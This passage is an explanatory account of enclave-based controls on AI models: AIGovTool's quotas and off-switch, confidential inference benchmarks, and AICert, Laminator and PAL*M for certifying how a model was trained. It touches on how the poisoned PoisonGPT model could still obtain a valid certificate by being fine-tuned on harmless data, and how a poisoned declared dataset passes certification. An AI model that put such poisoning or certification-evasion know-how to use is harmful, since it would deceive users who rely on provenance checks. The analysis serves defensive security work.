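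Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes the procedure. The custodian supplies an enclave program and sets the number of queries the borrower may make. The borrower starts the enclave, which does not yet contain the model. The enclave then sends an attestation report to the custodian's server. If the report shows that the enclave is running the right program on genuine SGX hardware, the custodian sends the weights through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.

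Before each query, the enclave checks with the custodian's server whether the borrower has any allowance left. When the allowance runs out, the custodian can grant more or refuse. The custodian can also switch the model off entirely by shutting down its own server, since the enclave rejects every query when it cannot get approval. Mithril demonstrated the quota and the off-switch with COVIDNet, a small medical model.

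Since the enclave needs permission for every query, a borrower cannot escape control by disconnecting the machine from the internet. But a fault at the custodian's end would also cut off a borrower who had done nothing wrong. The quota limits only how much a borrower uses the model, so a borrower could use the whole quota for harmful requests.

All of these controls depend on the enclave keeping the weights secret. A borrower who extracted them once could run a copy indefinitely, with no quota or working off-switch. Protecting leased weights is harder than protecting a hospital's scans because the borrower has the machine in its own building, can take it apart, and can keep trying for as long as the lease lasts. A cloud employee attacking BlindAI would have to work unnoticed inside the employer's data centre. BlindAI, on which Mithril based AIGovTool, had excluded attackers with physical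 access from its threat model.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the prototype was "not necessarily deployable as is", because it ran on Intel CPUs, which were too slow, and because certain hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. Mithril also instructed users to deploy it on rented Azure machines, so following the instructions would not test the case in which the borrower owns the hardware. Mithril Security's *aigovtool* (2023) was last changed on the day of the announcement, according to its repository listing.

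Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports that academic researchers demonstrated new physical attacks on enclave technologies from Intel, AMD and Nvidia in 2025. Intel (2025) maintained that such attacks were outside the scope of its protections. A hospital that rents from a large cloud provider with guarded buildings may be able to accept that exclusion, but for a custodian it leaves out the most important attacker.

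### Confidential inference in 2025 and 2026

Several large companies now offer what Mithril was trying to build. The AI developer Cohere sells a service that runs models inside confidential virtual machines. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, Intel's attestation service checks these machines, so the cloud provider isn't checking its own. Google Cloud publishes software that opens an attested TLS connection before a customer sends a prompt, as BlindLlama's client did. The largest models need several GPUs, and Nvidia has added a confidential-computing mode for groups of eight H100 or H200 GPUs, though it left the links between them unencrypted to save time.

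Measurements of the cost in speed vary widely:

- Chrapek and colleagues found that an H100 lost 4 to 8% of its throughput in confidential mode. CPU enclaves usually lost less than 10%.
- Biderman and colleagues measured an average loss of 22% for a model with 3 billion weights and 0.3% for one with 32 billion.
- Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, saw the output of Mistral-7B fall from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, a loss of 15%. A larger Qwen model lost 17%. (Their own figures of 17.7% and 21.1% are higher because they divide by the slower speed.) They advise operators to reserve 15 to 25% extra capacity.
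- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured losses of 1 to 3% on Nvidia's newer B200 with well-tuned software, and 30 to 40% with standard settings. Training lost 10 to 13%.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, traced much of the loss to communication between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU computes at almost full speed in confidential mode, but each instruction to start a piece of work takes about 12 microseconds longer to send because the system encrypts it. In their test, one step of text generation needed about 181 such instructions, and confidential mode lengthened the step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When they bundled the instructions into one package, the step took 2,589 microseconds in confidential mode and 2,500 without it.

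This helps explain why the penalty tends to be larger for small models, which do less computation per instruction. The effect of handling many requests together is less clear. Chrapek and colleagues found that larger batches reduced the penalty, and *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same on the H200. But Biderman and colleagues found that the penalty rose significantly with batches of 32 or more. Different software settings may explain some of the disagreement.

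Developers of advanced models also have their own reason to adopt enclaves. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that an enclave that hides users' prompts can also hide the developer's weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security firm since renamed Irregular, sets out design principles for such a system but does not describe a working service.

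Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the weights to stay encrypted everywhere outside the enclave. A separate key server should release the decryption key only after checking the enclave's attestation, much as AIGovTool's custodian held back the model. They recommend logging every use of the key, and for especially risky models they suggest keeping the key server offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights. The key server also has to reject old enclave versions with known flaws, because an attacker could otherwise start one, pass attestation and break into it.

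They also ask that the model's owner, the cloud provider and the customer all be able to inspect the enclave's source code. But if one of them compiles the program alone, that party could add something the others never see. Their preferred remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program and can compare it with the one in use.

For models whose theft would be most dangerous, the paper adopts stricter conditions from a RAND report on securing weights. RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading cyber organisations to the most capable states. At these levels, the enclave must generate and keep the encryption key itself, so even the developer's key server never holds it. The hardware must also resist physical attacks, and Intel does not promise protection against those published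 in 2025.

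## 2024 to 2026: AICert certifies how a model was fine-tuned, and the company is acquired

BlindLlama could show users which weights a server had loaded, but not how those weights had been made. Mithril had advertised AICert, a tool for that purpose, in its PoisonGPT post. A year later, Millet's *AICert v1.0* presented the first full release as the company's answer to PoisonGPT. The Future of Life Institute supported the work, as it had supported AIGovTool.

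AICert produces an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a document that lists what went into a model and is cryptographically tied to the model's weights. The name comes from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists a product's parts. In November 2023 the US Army requested information on AIBOMs for its Project Linchpin, according to Aguirre and Millet's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (2024). Most published models instead come with a model card, a description that the developer writes. *AIBoMGen* (2026), which presents a later AIBOM generator, points out that without cryptographic checks or outside oversight, a model card is only the developer's own statement.

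### Why publishing the recipe proves little

With a reproducible build, customers can check a program against its published source code. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, and Millet argued that this does not work for models, because training twice with identical code and data can give different weights. A developer could therefore publish a clean dataset with a model trained on something else, and a customer who retrained the model and got different weights could not tell whether the dataset was the cause.

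Part of the variation comes from choices a developer can hold constant, such as the random order of the training examples. The rest comes from the hardware. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. On a machine that kept three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 would round to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 would round to 101. GPUs split long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. Every training step builds on the one before, so small differences grow, and even one differing digit changes the file's hash.

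Mithril Security overstated the problem on its *AICert* product page when it concluded that there was "no way to prove a model comes from a specific training procedure". *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) lists several attempts at such a proof. Srivastava and colleagues proposed a training scheme that controls hardware differences so that an auditor can repeat a run. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed that developers use a record of training to prove how they trained a model, but other researchers found that a dishonest developer could easily evade the check.

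Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove mathematically, without revealing the data, that it carried out a calculation correctly. But they are slow. One proof took 72 seconds for a single pass over about 262,000 records with logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 15 minutes to verify one training iteration of VGG11, a small image classifier, and a full training run takes many iterations. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) argues that the approach can still work for the most advanced models.

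In 2024, cost was the main obstacle to checking a large model's training by repeating it. Even an auditor who could repeat the run exactly would have to pay for it a second time. AICert avoids the second run by having a TPM record and sign measurements of the original.

### One fine-tuning run, step by step

Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), the project's README, includes a sample configuration that fine-tunes TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, on 2,000 example instructions. The README and Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* describe a run as follows.

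1. The developer builds a disk image containing an operating system, the AICert server and Axolotl, an open-source program for fine-tuning. The build also produces a file of the measurements that a machine started from this image should record.
2. AICert starts a virtual machine with a GPU on Azure from the image. As the machine boots, the vTPM records the firmware in PCRs 0 to 3 and the operating system's kernel in PCR 4.
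3. The server puts a hash of its TLS certificate into PCR 15. The developer's client checks the machine's measurements, connects, and sends the training configuration.
4. The server downloads the base model and the dataset in the exact versions named in the configuration, and hashes them into PCR 14.
5. Axolotl trains the model in a container with no outside connection, so it can use only what the server has already downloaded.
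6. The server hashes the resulting weights into PCR 8, and the vTPM signs a quote containing all the registers.
7. The developer receives the new weights and the certificate, and can publish them together.

A customer then runs a command that checks whether a genuine TPM signed the quote and whether the boot measurements match the expected values. Because each developer chooses the model and data, AICert has no preset hashes for the inputs and outputs, so the customer has to compare those by hand.

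Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* appears to give the wrong instructions for this comparison. It tells customers to use SHA-256 hashes, which have 64 hexadecimal digits, for GitHub commits and SHA-1 hashes, which have 40, for other input files. But the README identifies its model and dataset versions by 40-digit commit hashes labelled "sha1", and its sample PCR values have 64 digits. The documentation has probably swapped the two names, so a customer who followed it would calculate the wrong kind of hash for a data file and see a mismatch even with a genuine certificate.

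The signed quote shows only that PCR 14 held one value and PCR 8 another. To conclude that these inputs produced these weights, the customer must rely on the boot measurements, which identify the server program. That program fills PCR 8 only after training on whatever it recorded in PCR 14. A back door could let the program certify any weights, which is why Mithril asked the community to inspect its code.

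The check also depends on where the expected measurements come from. In the README's instructions, the developer builds the image and copies the measurement files to the machine that does the checking. A customer who accepted those files from the developer would be letting the developer decide which measurements pass. To avoid this, the customer would have to rebuild the image from the source code or get the measurements from a third party that had done so.

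AICert, like BlindLlama, requires trust in the cloud provider, although Mithril's documentation calls the result "irrefutable proof of model provenance". This matters less for AICert than for BlindLlama, because AICert handles only public data and a cloud company has little reason to forge a certificate for someone else's model. It would matter a great deal if the cloud company had trained the model itself.

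### Would AICert have stopped PoisonGPT?

If EleutherAI had been able to publish a certificate for GPT-J, a school that checked Mithril's altered file against it would have rejected the file. The edit changed one matrix, so the file's hash would have differed from the one in the certificate. Mithril also could not have obtained a matching certificate for the edited file, because the AICert server certifies only weights from its own training run.

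The comparison protects a school only if the school makes it. A teacher who forgot the "h" in EleutherAI would have reached the impostor's page and found no certificate, but probably wouldn't have been suspicious, because very few models have one.

An attacker could also obtain a valid certificate by fine-tuning the poisoned GPT-J through AICert on harmless history lessons. The false answer about Gagarin might well survive lessons that never mention the moon. The certificate would be accurate, with the hashes of the poisoned base model and the lessons in PCR 14. The school could detect the problem from the certificate only by comparing the base model's hash with one obtained from the real EleutherAI.

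Model signing deals with impersonation with less effort. A publisher signs the hash of its file with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the file came from that publisher and hasn't changed since. The school would still need EleutherAI's real key, because a signature by the impostor "EleuterAI" would pass a check against the impostor's key. Signing also doesn't show how the publisher made the model, so a developer who had trained on poisoned documents could still sign the result. An AICert certificate documents a training run but doesn't by itself establish who ordered it, so a careful publisher would use both.

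Aguirre and Millet object that a project called Model Transparency did not support GPUs. This is a serious problem for recording how a model was trained, but signing a finished file does not require a GPU.

### Ingredients that nobody has inspected

Aguirre and Millet wrote that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors", but later in the same article they conceded that the project had "yet to address the detection of poisoned models and datasets". These statements are consistent only if introducing a backdoor means adding something beyond the declared inputs. AICert can show that no undeclared data entered the run, but if the declared dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, AICert certifies them too. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* more accurately states that the tool does not audit code or data and that somebody else has to inspect both.

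The same page advertises that developers can prove their model "was not trained on copyrighted, biased or non-consensual" personal data. But AICert worked only for fine-tuning, so no certificate covered the data used to train the base model. In the sample run, the certificate would document the 2,000 instructions used for fine-tuning but not the roughly three trillion tokens on which TinyLlama was pretrained.

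The figure for training compute is incomplete for the same reason. AICert takes it from the training software, Hugging Face's transformers library. Mithril argued that this was more accurate than multiplying the GPU's maximum speed by the training time, which gives only an upper limit. The argument is reasonable for a single run. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that regulators increasingly use a model's cumulative training compute to decide which rules apply to it. A developer could certify a small final run and leave out the much larger ones before it.

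AICert also required an Azure account and training data that was publicly available online. The data requirement excluded many of Mithril's earlier customers. A hospital could not have used AICert for a model fine-tuned on patient records, and a hash alone would not have helped an outsider who was not allowed to see those records. No outside firm had audited the tool, and Aguirre and Millet acknowledged that nobody had yet tested its robustness.

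### Laminator: certifying facts about private data

Duddu, who has used PoisonGPT in a talk to illustrate why model cards need verification, worked on the problem of private data with colleagues in Canada and Finland. Their system, Laminator, runs a short Python program inside an SGX enclave. The program calculates a property of a dataset or model, and the hardware signs the result and the relevant hashes together.

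Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a hospital trained its model on enough female patients. A dataset enclave reads the confidential records, calculates the share of women, and signs both that figure and the dataset's hash. A training enclave then trains the model and signs the hashes of the dataset, the settings and the finished weights. Because both attestations contain the same dataset hash, the regulator can conclude that the model was trained on data with that share of women, without seeing the records. Another enclave can attest the model's accuracy on a test set. No enclave can calculate whether the test set is suitable for medicine, so Laminator also accepts signed statements from outside experts.

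Duddu and colleagues tested six small models, the largest with 14.7 million weights. Proof of training added 0.32% to the running time for the smallest model and 0.01% or less for the four that classified faces or film reviews. These figures exclude any slowdown from the enclave itself, because the baseline was the same training already running inside an enclave. That training ran slowly on a CPU, taking 59 hours for a film-review classifier with about two million weights.

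Attesting a single prediction added far more time in proportion. The smallest model took 0.75 milliseconds to load its input, make a prediction and store it, and the attestation took another 29.67 milliseconds. The researchers reduced the attestation time to 0.88 milliseconds by having the hardware certify a signing key once and then using that key for each prediction. They list the remaining overhead as 1.17%, but 0.88 milliseconds on top of 0.75 is 117%.

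### PAL\*M: from small classifiers to language models

Two years later, much of the same team extended the idea to language models with PAL\*M. It runs in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, with an H100 GPU in confidential mode, so unlike AICert, it doesn't require trust in the cloud provider's hypervisor. Its threat model does exclude physical attacks.

Large datasets make this harder. They often do not fit in protected memory, so the training program reads records from an ordinary disk in random order. Someone who controls the disk could let the enclave hash the genuine dataset and then supply altered records during training. PAL\*M prevents this by hashing each record at the moment of use. An ordinary running hash, like the one in a PCR, would give a different result for each reading order, so the system uses a multiset hash, which ignores order:

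MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

Here h(b) is the hash of record b, treated as a number, and M_b is how many times the program reads that record. The system multiplies these numbers in a finite field. The prototype does this by keeping only the remainder after division by a 2,048-bit prime.

With the prime 101 and three records that hash to 5, 7 and 20, the product is 700 and the remainder is 94, whatever the order of the records. If an attacker replaces the last record with one that hashes to 9, the product is 315 and the remainder is 12. The system attaches each record's position number before hashing it. Otherwise an attacker could reorder the records, which can bias a model, without changing the remainder.

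Chantasantitam and colleagues measured these running times. In the first three rows the program read its data from disk.

| Task | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min |
| Training GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 401 min | 425 min |
| Calculating a statistic over a collection of books | 332 min | 577 min |
| Answering a single question with Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s |
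| A session of 50 questions with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s |

Hashing a record takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds whatever the task. This adds little to fine-tuning Llama, which takes 311 milliseconds per record, but a lot to computing the statistic, which takes less than four. When the model answers questions, most of the extra time is spent hashing its 15 gigabytes of weights, which the system does once per session. The paper calculates overhead as a share of the total time, including the overhead itself, so its percentages are lower than the increase over the original time. For the statistic, it reports an overhead of 42.5%, although the task took 74% longer.

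AICert's central idea is therefore practical for fine-tuning, even with stronger hardware protection and private data. However, the prototype used one GPU, and the researchers left distributed training, which developers use for the largest models, to future work.

A commercial product also uses this approach. In the talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, the product's makers reported certifying the full pipeline of a model called MindEye 2 without having to reproduce it, with a computing overhead of about 10%.

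### Web agents and the sale to H Company

Work on AICert stopped almost as soon as Mithril announced it. As of May 2025, the code had last changed on 25 June 2024, four weeks before Aguirre and Millet's article appeared. They had named support for Azure's confidential GPUs as the next step. The README still included a warning against running AICert in production. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeated that warning as of August 2025, although it listed AICert under commercial off-the-shelf solutions.

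By the time AICert came out, Mithril had moved its resources to web automation. Its new tool, LaVague, takes an objective in ordinary language, such as printing the installation steps for a piece of software. A "world model" examines the current web page and produces instructions, and an "action engine" turns them into code that carries them out.

The buyer was H Company, a Paris startup that also builds AI agents. Veterans of Google's DeepMind founded it under the name Holistic, and it released its first product in November 2024, according to Euronews (2024). It had raised $220 million before then.

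The purchase date is uncertain, and neither company seems to have announced one. Sifted's *Secretive AI startup H Company releases series of new agents* (3 June 2025) reports that H "quietly acquired" Mithril in 2024. Dealroom, a company database, gives May 2025. The 2024 date is more likely because Sifted had interviewed H's chief executive, Charles Kantor, about the purchase. Dealroom's date may be when the news came out.

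Kantor told Sifted that H had bought Mithril mainly for security and for talent in that field. He added that web automation, the technology behind tools like LaVague, "was not our angle" and that H did not use it in its products. This does not establish whether H has used Mithril's enclave software.
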